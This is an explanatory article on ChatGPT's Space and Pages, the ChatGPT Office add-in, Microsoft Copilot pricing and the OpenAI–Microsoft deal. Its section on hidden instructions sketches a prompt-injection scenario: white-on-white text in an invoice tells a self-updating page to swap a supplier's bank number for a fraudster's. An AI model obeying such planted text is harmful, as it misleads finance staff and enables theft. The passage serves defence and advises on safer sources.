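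Business customers can't get around this by sharing the original conversation. According to OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, anyone outside the workspace who opens a link to a shared chat sees ChatGPT's home page with a message that they have no access.

The agency will usually have to send the client a copy as a separate file, and then someone at the agency has to transfer the client's comments from the copy to the page. Space was supposed to end this kind of copying. It can do so among colleagues who all have paid accounts, but most of the work remains when two companies share a document.

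One advantage of having no public link is that anyone who receives a forwarded Space link still needs permission to open the document. With many file-sharing services, a confidential document can leak when somebody forwards a link that works for anyone.

### A restricted file on a shared page

A more likely leak starts with an ordinary request to ChatGPT. Suppose a head of department is one of three people who can read a SharePoint file about planned job cuts. While writing next year's plan on a page shared with fifteen colleagues, the manager asks ChatGPT to add a paragraph on staffing.

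ChatGPT can read the SharePoint file because the manager has connected SharePoint and has permission to open the file. ChatGPT summarises it in a paragraph on the page. All fifteen colleagues can now read about the job cuts, although none of them can open the file.

OpenAI's rules allow for this, since they keep the manager's chats private but not what ChatGPT puts on the page. SharePoint's permissions on the file don't apply to a summary stored elsewhere.

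People could already cause the same problem by copying a paragraph into an email, but they chose the paragraph and knew where it came from. The manager in this example asked about staffing in general and may not realise which files ChatGPT used. The colleagues cannot check either, since the conversation is private.

Once the paragraph is on the page, removing someone's access to the file doesn't stop them from reading it there. Deleting the paragraph helps only if nobody has read it and no colleague's ChatGPT has used it in another document.

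The simplest precaution is to write the paragraph on a private page, ask ChatGPT which files it used, and move the text once it is safe to share. Administrators can also stop ChatGPT from reading the file. Microsoft 365 lets companies attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to files and emails, and OpenAI has a help article on excluding SharePoint files with selected labels. In October, OpenAI also gave Enterprise administrators new controls over what ChatGPT can read in Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook email. Technical blocks are more dependable than asking staff to be careful, although labels work only on files that someone has labeled.

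### How a page updates itself

Altman's example at the conference was a page that checks a team's channel and rewrites itself. This feature, "Keep updated", was missing at launch, and OpenAI has not said when it added it. The September notes on Space and Pages do not mention automatic updates. By 20 November, OpenAI's notes described them as available for both pages and slides, so they probably arrived between September and then.

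A user starts by telling ChatGPT what to keep current. One of OpenAI's examples is a project plan updated to reflect decisions made in Slack. It can be hard to tell from the messages what has been decided. One person might write "Friday works for me", another might object an hour later, and they might then settle it by phone, leaving no record in Slack. A useful instruction would specify the channel, whose messages count as final, and which parts of the page ChatGPT must not change.

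The user then connects the sources. What ChatGPT can read depends on the user's account in the other service, the permissions the user has approved and the organisation's settings. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that when ChatGPT uses an app, it may also send the app relevant parts of the conversation, and relevant memories if Memory is switched on.

Automatic updates make the restricted-file problem worse. If a page draws on a private Slack channel and forty people can read the page, material from the channel may reach all forty every morning without anyone asking for it that day.

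凤凰网 reported that Space works with scheduled tasks, ChatGPT's feature for jobs that run at set times. OpenAI's *Tasks in ChatGPT* lists limits of five active scheduled tasks on Plus, ten on Business, and fifteen on Pro and Enterprise. If each self-updating page uses one task, a Plus subscriber could have only five such pages at a time.

ChatGPT can also start some automations when something changes in a connected app. That would suit a page people consult all day, while a schedule is enough for a Friday report. OpenAI's release notes do not specify whether self-updating pages use a schedule or respond to changes in connected apps.

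The last step is review, which users may have to arrange themselves. OpenAI mentions no approval step, so it is safest to assume that new text goes straight onto the page. One person should be responsible for reading it after each update. It also helps to ask ChatGPT to put the date and a short list of changes at the top. Updates can stop, for instance when the person who set them up disconnects Slack, and the date lets readers see that the page may be out of date.

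### Teams and team tasks

An update that depends on one employee's account becomes a problem when that employee leaves. To address this, OpenAI announced two features for groups of coworkers on 29 September, alongside Space. Its release notes list both for Enterprise workspaces and neither for Business.

A team is a saved list of colleagues with whom a user can share a page or a whole project space, which is a user's collection of pages and files inside Space. Joining a team does not give members access to one another's chats or app connections, and it does not override the organisation's access controls. But a team may gain members after someone has shared a page with it, so the author of a sensitive page could easily lose track of who can read it.

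For a team task, such as the weekly update posted to Slack, an administrator first connects an approved tool. The team's owner can then enable that connection for everyone, so members don't each have to connect the same account. Members can set the task to run on a schedule or in response to an event. If the person who wrote the instructions moves to another job, a colleague can take over the task.

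OpenAI says that with a shared connection, the connected account determines what a task can read and do. If the administrator connects an account that can open the company's entire Google Drive, a task for the marketing team may be able to use payroll files that nobody in marketing can open. An account that can see only the project's folders would avoid this, but someone would have to maintain that account.

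| Plan | Can open shared pages | Teams and team tasks | Active scheduled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | 3 |
| Go | Not on OpenAI's list | No | 3 |
| Plus | Yes, as Space reaches the account | No | 5 |
| Pro | Yes | No | 15 |
| Business | Yes | None announced | 10 |
| Enterprise | Yes, if the organisation allows sharing | Yes, with permission | 15 |

For a small company on Business, the missing team features are probably more a nuisance than an obstacle, because ten people can share pages by name. At a company of several thousand, where people change departments every week, sharing by hand would soon leave the wrong people with access.

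### What administrators can control

Most of the documented controls for Space itself concern sharing. No release note up to 2 December announces the end of the opt-in preview for Enterprise.

Library's controls were more detailed. Administrators could decide whether members could share files or change permissions, for the whole workspace or by role. Turning sharing off prevented new shares and permission changes, but people who already had access kept it. If Space works the same way, an administrator who discovers a leak can't end it by turning sharing off. Doing so might also stop the page's owner from removing readers, so it would be safer to remove them first.

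For Space, OpenAI's release notes do not cover retention (how long a provider keeps content, including content users have deleted), audit logs (records of who opened or changed something) or data residency (storage of a customer's data in an agreed region). OpenAI has published rules on some of these subjects for other parts of ChatGPT, and an administrator could easily mistake them for rules about Space.

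| Question | Documented for Space | Documented for something else |
|---|---|---|
| How long does content stay? | Nothing in the release notes | The organisation's retention policies apply to locked chats |
| Who opened or changed it? | Nothing in the release notes | The Compliance Platform, OpenAI's service for company records, includes logs of chat messages |
| Where does OpenAI store it? | Nothing in the release notes | New Sites, which are websites made in ChatGPT, follow a workspace's US or EU region |

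These gaps would matter in the job cuts example. The company would want to know which of the fifteen colleagues had opened the page before the manager deleted the paragraph, and it could find out only from an audit log. If an employee later sued, the company might also have to produce the deleted version.

The summary of OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Space: sharing, data, and controls* describes guidance on managing access and on how Memory and model training settings apply to shared content. It does not mention retention, logs or storage regions. OpenAI may well cover these in its contracts with large customers, who routinely ask about them. A business that has to meet legal requirements should get the answers in writing before it moves personnel files or contracts into Space.

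### Mistakes and hidden instructions

An agent can make the same ordinary mistakes on a shared page as a person, such as reading 10/11 as 11 October when the supplier meant 10 November. But colleagues may check a page less carefully if they believe it updates itself, and an automatic update can copy the wrong date into a presentation before anyone notices.

Hidden instructions are another risk. A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, so it can follow an instruction in a document as if the user had given it. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a prompt injection. Suppose a company keeps its suppliers' bank details on a page that updates from incoming email. A fraudster could send an invoice containing an instruction to replace one supplier's account number with the fraudster's own, written in white text on a white background,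 where a person wouldn't see it. If the attack worked, the page the finance department relies on would show the fraudster's number.

This risk exists wherever an AI system reads text written by strangers, not only in Space. Shared pages can increase the damage, though, because many people rely on the result and nobody may be watching when the update runs.

OpenAI's main safeguard for Dots is the owner's control over what a Dot may do on its own. On 2 December OpenAI began adding an Activity view, which shows what a Dot is working on, has finished and is monitoring. The same day, it made Dots available to adults on Plus in supported regions and to Pro users in the European countries excluded at launch. Dots can now sign in to some websites with saved passwords if the owner approves. Approval matters because a Dot that follows a hidden instruction could do more harm inside an online account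 than on a page.

OpenAI has also described safeguards for workspace agents, a separate feature from April 2026 that lets teams build and share agents. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that answers employees' questions in Slack and reports new problems. According to Claw Times' *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, Replacing Custom GPTs with Team-Level Automation* (2026), the agents have built-in protection against prompt injection, and administrators can suspend any agent. OpenAI may use similar protection when ChatGPT updates a page, but its notes on Space do not mention any or give figures on how often prompt injection attacks succeed.

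Until OpenAI publishes more, companies can reduce the risk by choosing sources carefully. A Slack channel that only employees can write in is safer than an inbox open to anyone, though an employee can still paste in a stranger's text. Bank details do not belong on a self-updating page. They change so rarely that someone can phone the supplier and type in the new number.

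## Inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint: the ChatGPT add-in and Microsoft's Copilot

A company can use ChatGPT on its contracts without moving them into Space. OpenAI offers an add-in, an extension that runs inside another company's program, for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, runs in the same programs, so a person writing in Word may have a choice of two rival assistants, both of which use OpenAI's technology.

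### The ChatGPT add-in

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Excel first, as a beta on 5 March 2026, and opened it to all plans on 5 May, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). The technology site Thurrott reported the PowerPoint beta on 21 May. OpenAI added Word on 17 September, twelve days before it announced Pages. One add-in covers all three programs, so anyone who had installed it for Excel did not need to install anything else for Word.

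OpenAI's listing on Microsoft Marketplace, Microsoft's shop for add-ins, now marks the Word, Excel and PowerPoint versions as generally available, so the PowerPoint sidebar is no longer a beta. The add-in works with every ChatGPT plan, including Free and Go. Someone on the Free plan can therefore ask ChatGPT to rewrite a Word document, although they cannot read a page in Space.

In Word, ChatGPT can draft a document from notes, rewrite anything from a sentence to a whole section, and answer questions about the text. It can also add tables, charts and, in some cases, footnotes, which OpenAI has not documented for Pages. The user can still use Word's other features, including tracked changes and page numbers.

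An add-in makes the most difference in Excel, because a spreadsheet's value lies in its formulas. If a project manager asks why the budget forecast has risen, ChatGPT can follow the formulas from sheet to sheet and link its answer to the cells it used. When it builds something new, it writes ordinary formulas and Excel does the arithmetic, so a colleague can check the calculation without knowing anything about AI. OpenAI wrote at the launch that ChatGPT asks permission before it changes a workbook, and that users can undo its edits.

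With the Excel launch, OpenAI also published results from its own test of investment-banking tasks, such as building a linked forecast of a company's income, assets and cash. GPT-5 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87.3%. The test measured the models, not the add-in, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. The results may still explain why OpenAI chose finance workers as its first audience.

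The add-in seems weakest in PowerPoint. OpenAI warns that it may not yet support editing PowerPoint's own charts, detailed work on shapes, animations, complex templates or custom fonts. A deck full of charts will probably need some manual work. OpenAI advises users to duplicate an important file before asking for changes.

The add-in also has no access to ChatGPT's memory, and its chats do not appear in the user's ChatGPT history. A user who has discussed a plan in ChatGPT therefore has to explain it again in Word or paste it in. Pages avoids this step, but using it means giving up Word's features.

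### Who pays for the add-in and who must allow it

The add-in is free to install, but using it counts towards the limits of the user's ChatGPT plan. The Free and Go plans include a small amount of use. On Plus, Pro and Business, the add-in shares an allowance with ChatGPT's other agent features, so a week of heavy work on slides leaves less for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI estimates that a typical PowerPoint task uses between 20 and 110 credits, the unit it uses to bill extra use. It gives no such estimate for Word. OpenAI charges Enterprise customers for Word by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, at the same rates that software developers pay.

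A company's ChatGPT administrator can turn Word access on or off, and it has been on by default for Enterprise since 1 October. The company's Microsoft 365 administrator must also allow the add-in, so an employee with ChatGPT Enterprise may still find no ChatGPT button in Word. If the company blocks Microsoft's add-in store, the Microsoft 365 administrator can upload an installation file and choose which employees get the add-in.

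The add-in also involves a second company, OpenAI, which has to process the file's text to respond. OpenAI's help page warns that Microsoft's terms for add-ins may also allow Microsoft to read PowerPoint files. For a company that already stores its presentations with Microsoft, sending them to OpenAI is the bigger change. An administrator should check the company's contracts with OpenAI and Microsoft before employees use the add-in on confidential work.

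### ChatGPT in Microsoft Teams

On 29 September, the day it announced Space, OpenAI made ChatGPT available inside Teams and Slack for Enterprise customers. Employees can send @ChatGPT a direct message or mention it in a channel where their organisation has enabled it. It can answer questions, summarise a discussion or draft something with the group. For example, a team discussing a delivery date could ask it to list what people have agreed and what is still open.

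The add-in works through one person's ChatGPT account, but the version in Teams belongs to the organisation. An administrator writes its instructions and connects it to company tools. As with team tasks, what it can read depends on which accounts are connected. Everyone in a shared conversation sees its replies, so news of the job cuts could leak there, as it could on a shared page.

### What Copilot does in the same programs

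For a single edit, Copilot and the ChatGPT add-in do much the same thing. In Word, Copilot can write a first draft from notes or another file, change the tone of a passage and summarise a long document. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* says people can review Copilot's changes in the original file, so they don't need extra copies. In Excel, Copilot helps with formulas, charts and questions about the data, and in PowerPoint it can turn a document into slides.

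The bigger difference is that Copilot has easier access to information about the user's work. Microsoft already stores many companies' emails, meetings, chats and documents, and a system called Work IQ makes them available to Copilot and other agents. If the project manager asks for a reply to a supplier, Copilot can draw on last week's email and the notes from Tuesday's meeting without anyone attaching them. ChatGPT can reach much of the same material, but only after someone has connected it to the relevant apps.

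Copilot also uses several models and usually chooses between them automatically. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 would be the preferred model in Copilot, according to ITdaily's *Green light for GPT-5.6*. Earlier that week, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft would rely more on its own models to save money. Both reports seem to have been right. On 29 July, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that a small Microsoft model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. The transcript, Microsoft's *FY26 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference Call* (2026), gives no test scores. Users would probably notice a change of model only on unusual or difficult tasks.

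For longer jobs, Microsoft has two kinds of agent. Cowork, which became generally available in June, carries out multi-step tasks using the customer's work data. It could, for example, collect the figures for a monthly review, put them in a spreadsheet and prepare the slides. Autopilots run for long periods with less supervision. One of them, an always-on personal agent, is Microsoft's closest equivalent to a Dot.

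Microsoft has since combined chat, Cowork, Autopilots and a programming tool in a single Copilot app. Nadella told investors on 28 October that it had "all of Office built in", according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Microsoft is still releasing the app's new start page, so some customers see an older version.

Nadella had told investors about the plan for the new app in July, two months before OpenAI's conference, so it was probably not a reply to Space, though both put documents and agents in one place. Microsoft does not seem to have responded publicly to Space, and Nadella's prepared remarks in October did not mention it. When an analyst asked about AI models, Nadella said Microsoft was thrilled with OpenAI's progress on Astra. Microsoft had reason to welcome that progress because it sells access to OpenAI's models too.

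### Copilot Pages

Microsoft introduced a similar shared document, Copilot Pages, in September 2024, two years before OpenAI's editor.

When a user clicks "Edit in Pages" under a Copilot reply, the text opens as a document beside the chat. Colleagues can edit it at the same time, and Copilot can add to it or answer questions about it. A page can also contain interactive charts and dashboards. OpenAI's editor, described earlier, is very similar. Its clearest addition is that users can assign a job to a Dot in a comment, although Microsoft's *Get started with Microsoft Copilot Pages* says users can ask agents to update a page from the chat.

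The two companies differ more on access. Anyone with a work account and storage in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's file services, can use Copilot Pages, even without a paid Copilot licence. People with a personal Microsoft 365 subscription can also use Copilot Pages. The whole staff of a company that already pays for Microsoft 365 can probably open a Copilot page today, but each of them would need a paid ChatGPT plan with Space to open one of OpenAI's pages.

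Microsoft also states that pages stay until the user deletes them, and administrators can read the storage rules for Loop, the older Microsoft program for shared notes that Copilot Pages relies on. OpenAI's release notes contain no similar information for Space, as the table on administrators' controls showed.

Microsoft recommends Copilot Pages for content that changes over time, such as project briefs, meeting notes and supplier comparisons, and still sells Word for everything else. After two years with its own AI document, Microsoft evidently thinks people still need a word processor. It has an obvious interest in that view, but the documents it lists are also the ones that Pages handles best, and none of them needs footnotes or a fixed page layout.

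### How many people pay for Copilot

Microsoft first published the number of paid Copilot seats on 28 January 2026. It had 15 million seats and 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*), or about one seat for every thirty subscribers. The seat count excludes people who use Copilot through a personal subscription.

By 29 July, the number of paid Copilot seats had passed 30 million. Microsoft gave no new total for commercial subscribers but said the total had grown 6% in a year, so roughly one subscriber in fifteen had a paid seat. Large orders included seats for 505,000 staff at NHS England, the public health service, and 200,000 at the bank HSBC.

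Millward (2026) noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, written for the trade publication CRN, that Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot in October. Microsoft said instead that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year. Without a starting number, nobody can work out from these increases how many daily users there are. Nadella also announced that Volkswagen would give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees.

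| | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid Copilot seats | 15 million | Over 30 million | No new figure |
| Paid Microsoft 365 commercial seats | 450 million | Up 6% in a year | Up 5% in a year |

Microsoft does not report Copilot's revenue separately either. At the small-business list price of $21 a month, 30 million seats would bring in about $7.6 billion a year. Large customers pay other prices and often get discounts, so the true figure could be quite different. For comparison, Microsoft's total revenue in the year to June was $331 billion.

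Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, for the quarter to 30 September, show that Microsoft 365 revenue from organisations and from consumers each grew by 17%. The figure for organisations also includes GitHub Copilot, a separate assistant for programmers, so it does not measure Office alone. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said revenue from organisations had beaten expectations because of GitHub Copilot.

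Hood also reported weak sales of some Microsoft 365 plans, including E3, a standard plan for large companies. She blamed Microsoft's own sales execution and expected some improvement by December. Space could not have caused the weak sales, because OpenAI announced it the day before the quarter ended. Customers may have been spending money on ChatGPT instead of E3 before Space existed, but the results contain no evidence of that.

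### What a team of 20 would pay

Suppose a design agency with 20 employees is choosing its software for next year. The prices below are US list prices in December 2026, before tax, with a one-year commitment. Microsoft 365 here means Business Standard, which includes the desktop versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Its price rose from $12.50 to $14 a month in July, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 for business is getting a price hike for enterprises* (2026). The price with Copilot comes from Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*, and the price of a standard ChatGPT seat comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*.

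| What the team buys | Per person, monthly | Team, monthly | Team, yearly | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 alone | $14 | $280 | $3,360 | The full version of Copilot; Space |
| Microsoft 365 with Copilot | $23.50 | $470 | $5,640 | Space and paid ChatGPT |
| Microsoft 365 and ChatGPT Business | $34 | $680 | $8,160 | The full version of Copilot |
| ChatGPT Business alone | $20 | $400 | $4,800 | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, business email and a shared spreadsheet editor |

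Copilot is the cheaper assistant to add, at $190 a month for the team against $400 for ChatGPT Business, because Microsoft sells it in a bundle. Copilot Business has a list price of $21 per person, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Launches Cheaper Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, AI Add-On for Small Organizations* explains that customers cannot buy it without a Microsoft 365 plan. Bought separately, the two would cost $35 per person, but the bundle costs $23.50. Since the plan alone costs $14, Microsoft is in effect charging $9.50 per person for Copilot, compared with OpenAI's $20 for ChatGPT Business. The bundle has been a permanent offer for up to 300 users since 1 July, according to Collab365's *Microsoft makes Copilot bundles permanent for small business customers*.

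The table leaves out charges for heavy use, which could change the comparison. Microsoft includes everyday AI in the price but bills separately for work that users hand over to agents. Since 1 December, this billing has been on by default for Copilot Business, with a limit of 4,000 credits per person per month. Microsoft has charged one cent per credit for Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool. At that rate, a 20-person team that used its full limit would pay another $800 a month, more than the price of the bundle itself. The administrator can lower the limit or set it to zero, which would be sensible in a small company before anyone tries an agent.

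ChatGPT Business also has usage limits, and the team can buy credits once it reaches them. A Premium seat allows more use but costs $100 a month, five times as much as a standard seat. The agency could give Premium seats to two people who use agents all day and standard seats to the rest, for $560 a month. If it paid monthly so that it could cancel, a standard seat would cost $25.

The first row includes more than it appears to. Employees can use Copilot Pages without a Copilot licence and install the ChatGPT add-in with free accounts, so the agency could try both companies' tools for $280 a month. But the free allowance is small, and each employee would have to check the privacy settings. On the Business plan, OpenAI does not train its models on the customer's data unless the customer agrees.

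In the second row, the agency has an assistant with access to its email and files, but no Space. In the third, it has Space and can use ChatGPT inside Office, but it must manage two contracts and two sets of permissions, and remove departing employees' access to both services.

The fourth row is the only one in which OpenAI would replace Microsoft. If the agency would pay for ChatGPT anyway, giving up Microsoft 365 would save $14 per person a month, or $280 in total. But the agency would need another email service, and it would have to work on its budget without a shared spreadsheet editor. It would also need another program to handle contracts that clients sent with tracked changes. One lost working day a month would probably cost the agency more than it saved.

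### File formats, administration and contracts

Companies may keep Office even if they like Pages, partly because switching would save them little. Switching is also difficult because they have years of files in Microsoft's formats, administrators who have set up Office's permissions, and contracts that haven't expired. How well these obstacles still protect Microsoft depends on how much editing people hand over to agents.

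Nadella has made Microsoft's case to investors, emphasizing data more than file formats. In July, he argued that companies should be able to replace any AI model with another while their data, permissions and working methods stay where they are. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, also reported a prediction that customers will increasingly choose suppliers who can prove they don't use a company's knowledge for their own benefit. On this view, customers can replace OpenAI's models more easily than they can move what they keep with Microsoft.

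OpenAI makes the opposite case mainly through the products it sells. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6* quotes the company's description of ChatGPT Work, released in July, as an agent that gathers information from a user's apps and produces finished spreadsheets, slides and documents. If the agent does the work, a user who wants a report may never open Word. That user chooses an agent first and has little reason to care which program is behind it.

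Nadella partly accepts this. An app with Office "built in" makes Word and Excel parts of an assistant, and Nadella now calls Copilot the new operating system for work. Microsoft has also begun to charge for what agents do as well as for each user. It presents this as extra revenue, but the change would also help Microsoft if agents did more of the work and customers needed fewer seats.

File formats look like the weakest of the three protections. Other programs have opened Office files for years, and agents can now edit the code inside a PowerPoint file directly, as PPTPilot did in the tests described earlier. A company can therefore send clients PowerPoint files without making them in PowerPoint. Microsoft still has an advantage in accuracy. A law firm or a bank wants the template, charts and numbering to stay intact through every edit, and agents still have trouble with some of these, according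 to OpenAI's own list of its add-in's limitations. That advantage should shrink as the models improve.

Administration gives Microsoft stronger protection, and agents may increase it. A company with a few thousand employees has to know who can open the file about job cuts, and if it also has a few thousand agents, it has to know which of them read the file and what they did with it. By October, customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for supervising them. Microsoft also helps control some of its competitors' agents. Nadella said that OpenAI's Codex was adopting a Microsoft system that limits what agents can do on a Windows computer. A company that switched its whole staff to OpenAI's agents could therefore still pay Microsoft to supervise those agents.

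OpenAI is trying to catch up with Microsoft on administrative controls. In October alone, it gave Enterprise administrators a way to set plugin access by role and a page for reviewing what outside applications can reach. But a company that adopted OpenAI's tools would still have to rebuild rules that it may have spent years refining in Microsoft's system.

Microsoft's contracts mostly delay any loss of customers. A small firm on an annual plan gains little by leaving mid-year, and large companies often sign for longer. But these contracts need not prevent customers from adding ChatGPT. A customer could move most of its writing to Pages and keep paying for Word until renewal, and Microsoft's revenue would look healthy in the meantime.

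For now, Microsoft's case seems stronger for large companies, because of administration, than for small ones. A 20-person agency has few permissions to rebuild and can move its current projects in a week. Hood said in October that growth in Microsoft 365 seats came mainly from small and medium-sized businesses and from frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff. If OpenAI starts to take customers from Office, the loss would probably appear first among those small businesses. Many pay by the year, so subscriptions that began just before Space launched will not come up for renewal until September 2027.

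## The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

When a small business replaces Office with ChatGPT, Microsoft loses a subscription but earns some money from the ChatGPT subscription. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, receives part of its revenue and rents it computing power through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft is also allowed to use OpenAI's technology in its own products until 2032.

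The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is not public. Outsiders have two short announcements, from October 2025 and April 2026, and Microsoft's disclosures to shareholders, so they can answer only some questions about Pages and Slides.

### The terms in force

The current agreement dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) described it in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and OpenAI would pay Microsoft part of its revenue until an independent panel confirmed the arrival.

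On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced these conditions with dates. Microsoft's *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* list the same new terms. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator on 29 July, shows no sign of a later amendment.

| Term | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
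|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | About 27% | About 25% at the end of June |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue that goes to Microsoft | Until AGI | Through 2030, at the same rate, up to a total cap |
| Share of revenue that Microsoft pays OpenAI | Not in the announcement | None |
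| Where OpenAI's products may run | Azure for its API, with exceptions | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | An extra $250 billion | Not in the announcement |

An API lets software developers use a model in their own programs. The old rule that tied OpenAI's API to Azure affected developers more than it affected Pages and Slides, because these are finished applications.

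### Whether OpenAI may sell office software

Neither announcement contains a ban on competing products. The contract could include an unpublished one, but the companies' behaviour makes that unlikely. Since July, OpenAI has been selling an agent that produces documents and spreadsheets, and Microsoft distributes the ChatGPT add-in for Word through its own shop. Microsoft has not publicly objected to any of this.

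Microsoft does object when it thinks its rights are at stake. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon's cloud division the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, but took no legal action. The April amendment probably settled the matter by letting OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud.

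Microsoft had also warned its shareholders about such competition before OpenAI announced Pages. In its July annual report, it wrote that many of the partners that supply it with AI technology "compete with us with respect to certain products and services". The report lists "AI-first application companies" among Office's competitors but names none. If Microsoft could stop OpenAI, its main AI supplier, from selling office software, it would have had a good reason to tell shareholders.

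The contract may become public if OpenAI sells shares on the stock market. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft of the necessary filing in June but had not decided when to go ahead. Companies that list in the United States normally have to publish their most important contracts, although they can black out sensitive passages.

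### Whether Microsoft may use the technology behind the tools

Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's "models and products" through 2032. Pages and Slides are products, so on a plain reading Microsoft could build on their code or design as well as the models behind them. The October announcement excludes only one product category, consumer hardware.

The companies have not publicly defined "products" or explained whether the licence covers technology that OpenAI acquires, such as anything in Slides that came from NextSlide. In its annual report, Microsoft describes its rights as covering OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure", for use in Microsoft's products, but does not mention applications.

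The October agreement set a separate term for Microsoft's research rights, which cover OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models. These rights were to last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement gives no new date for them, so it is unclear whether the old one still applies. This makes little difference for an office program, because Microsoft keeps its rights to the finished models either way.

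Microsoft probably has little use for the code behind Pages. It already has Copilot Pages, which does much the same thing, and Word and PowerPoint have far more features. OpenAI's models are more valuable to it. On its April earnings call, Microsoft said it was building on OpenAI's intellectual property to improve its products and reduce their running costs. If a new OpenAI model is much better at editing long documents, Microsoft can put it in Word.

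Until the licence ends, OpenAI can't expect to win customers from Office just by keeping its best released model out of Microsoft's programs. It has to compete on the editor, the price, or how well its agents work with the document.

Since April, OpenAI has also been free to license its technology to others. It could, for example, let another maker of office software use the editor behind Pages. Microsoft no longer has the exclusive rights that might have prevented this, but neither company has announced such a plan, and OpenAI would be helping a competitor to its own product.

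### What Microsoft receives from ChatGPT subscriptions

When the design agency from the earlier example pays for ChatGPT Business, some of its money probably goes to Microsoft. The companies have confirmed that OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft but have not published the rate or said which revenue counts. Quartz (2026) reported that a person familiar with the deal told CNBC the rate is 20%. In *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*, Mawson (2026) also writes that the agreement gives Microsoft a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

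If the share applies to revenue in general, it includes subscriptions. Nobody has reported an exception for them, and one would be surprising because subscriptions are among OpenAI's main products. But the contract might allow some costs or taxes to be deducted first, so 20% of the list price is only an estimate.

The cap is also secret. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts it at $38 billion, a figure neither company has confirmed. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach that amount after $190 billion of revenue. It is not clear from the report whether payments made before April count towards the cap.

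Because the total Microsoft can receive is capped, an extra customer may not increase it. If OpenAI were certain to reach the cap in 2029, for example, the agency's subscription would make it reach the cap slightly sooner, but Microsoft would receive the same total. A new subscriber increases Microsoft's total only if OpenAI would otherwise have stayed below the cap.

Microsoft does not publish the revenue share separately. In the year to June 2026, it recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, which includes both the share and OpenAI's spending on Azure and other services.

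### The Azure commitment

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The companies did not publish a schedule for the purchases. In April, they did not mention the commitment, but Particle News reported that it still stood.

If ChatGPT rewrites a user's page in an Azure data centre, Microsoft earns money from an editor that competes with Word. OpenAI has not said which company's computers run Space. Under the April terms, OpenAI's products should "ship first on Azure", unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. That phrase is unclear for a program that people open in a browser. It might refer to where the software runs, or to which cloud company can sell it first.

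OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft are growing quickly. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of its total, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which cites TechCrunch's reading of Microsoft's quarterly filing. That revenue averaged $6 billion a quarter over the previous four quarters. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June.

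Microsoft therefore needs OpenAI to find paying customers. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* reports that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, and that Microsoft has financed part of this revenue itself as an investor. That part can no longer be very large, because Microsoft had put $11.9 billion into OpenAI by June, about half of what it received from OpenAI in the previous year alone. OpenAI has to raise the rest from other investors or earn it, and office workers' monthly ChatGPT subscriptions are a good source of income.

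### The stake

The October 2025 announcement valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion. Nadella told investors that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed our investment". The stake has since fallen to about 25% because OpenAI has raised money from other investors, but it is probably worth more. Particle News reported that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in February, which would make a 25% stake worth $213 billion.

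A stake of this size gives Microsoft influence but not control, and a minority shareholder can't normally cancel a product. Any veto would have to be in the contract, and neither company has announced one.

Microsoft's profits would also be a poor measure of Pages' success. Under Microsoft's accounting method, its results do not simply follow investors' valuation of OpenAI. Its investment in OpenAI produced a net gain of only $207 million in the quarter to September, compared with a loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

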